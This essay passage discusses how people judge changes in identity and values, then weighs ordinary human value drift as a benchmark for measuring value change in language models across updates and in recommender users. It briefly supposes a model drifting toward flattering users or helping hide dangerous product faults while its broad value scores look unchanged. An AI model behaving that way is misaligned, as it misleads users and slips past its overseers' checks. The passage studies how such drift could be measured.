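People judge a change in someone by its kind as well as its size. In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments on which mental changes would most alter who a person is. Participants thought that changes in moral character mattered most. Memory, especially of one's own life, was fairly important, while perception and basic mental skills mattered little. In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols reported similar results from the families of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Moral changes predicted better than memory loss whether relatives felt the patient had become a different person.

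This is a reason to weight moral values heavily in any measure meant to match ordinary judgement. Parfit's cut-off, half the normal number of psychological connections, doesn't weight them heavily.

Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that the direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. He used the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod going through his head in 1848 and, as people usually tell it, became a much worse man. Some participants read about a kind Gage who became cruel, and others about a cruel Gage who became kind. Those who read that he became cruel were more inclined to think he was no longer the same person.

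No metric can match these judgements, because a metric gives the same distance in both directions. If we score Gage's kindness from 0 to 10, a fall from 8 to 2 and a rise from 2 to 8 are both a distance of 6. To treat the two changes differently, a measure would have to include a view about which values are better. People with different politics would disagree about that, so they could also disagree about whether someone is still the same person after a given change.

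One explanation for the asymmetry is that many people believe everyone has a true self that is good, so they see a man who becomes cruel, but not one who becomes kind, as losing himself. Some critics also doubt that these surveys are about identity in the strict sense. A woman may say that her husband isn't the man she married without thinking she is now married to somebody else. The participants may have meant only that Gage had become very unlike his old self, but that wouldn't explain why getting worse would make him more unlike it than getting better.

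### Ordinary human drift as a yardstick

Most of the measures of preference distance so far lack a natural unit, and ordinary human change could provide one. Suppose a language model fills in Schwartz's questionnaire before and after an update, and its two orderings of the ten values have a correlation of 0.40. The model has then changed more than at least three quarters of Vecchione and colleagues' respondents did in the first four years of the study. This comparison is easier to understand than a distance of 0.55 on some scale, and we could set a threshold at, say, the change that only one person in ten exceeds.

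It isn't clear which people to use for the comparison, though. A model with a correlation of 0.50 would be within the range of three quarters of respondents over the first four years but outside it over the next four, when the lower limit was 0.61. Teenagers or people who have just lived through a war would give different ranges. There is also no obvious reason to compare four years of someone's life with one software update. If a company allowed each monthly update to change a model as much as four years change a person, the model could go through 48 years' worth of change in a year.

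A more basic objection is that a usual amount of change is not necessarily acceptable. In a country sliding into fascism, it may be usual for people to become more tolerant of cruelty. The eighteenth-century man who refused to give black people rights lived among people who mostly kept their views on race all their lives. If he had changed his mind, the change would have been unusually large and would have exceeded a limit based on what was normal.

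The same amount of drift can do much more harm in a model than in a person. Societies have coped with ordinary drift in people for a very long time, partly because different people change in different directions and few of them have much power. But if a model that talks to millions of people becomes slightly more willing to flatter them, the change affects all of its conversations at once.

The questionnaire also covers only broad values. A model could rank benevolence, power and the other eight exactly as before and still start helping people hide dangerous faults in products. So a score within the human range shouldn't count as proof that an update is safe, although a score far outside it would be a good reason to investigate.

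Human drift is more useful for judging how an AI affects people. Carroll and colleagues had no data on how people's tastes would change without a recommender, but long-term studies of values could supply some. If the values of people who use a recommendation algorithm change much more over four years than those of similar people who don't, the difference is evidence that the algorithm changed them, whether or not the ordinary amount of change is acceptable. The comparison gets harder as more people use the algorithm, because it may also influence non-users through their friends.
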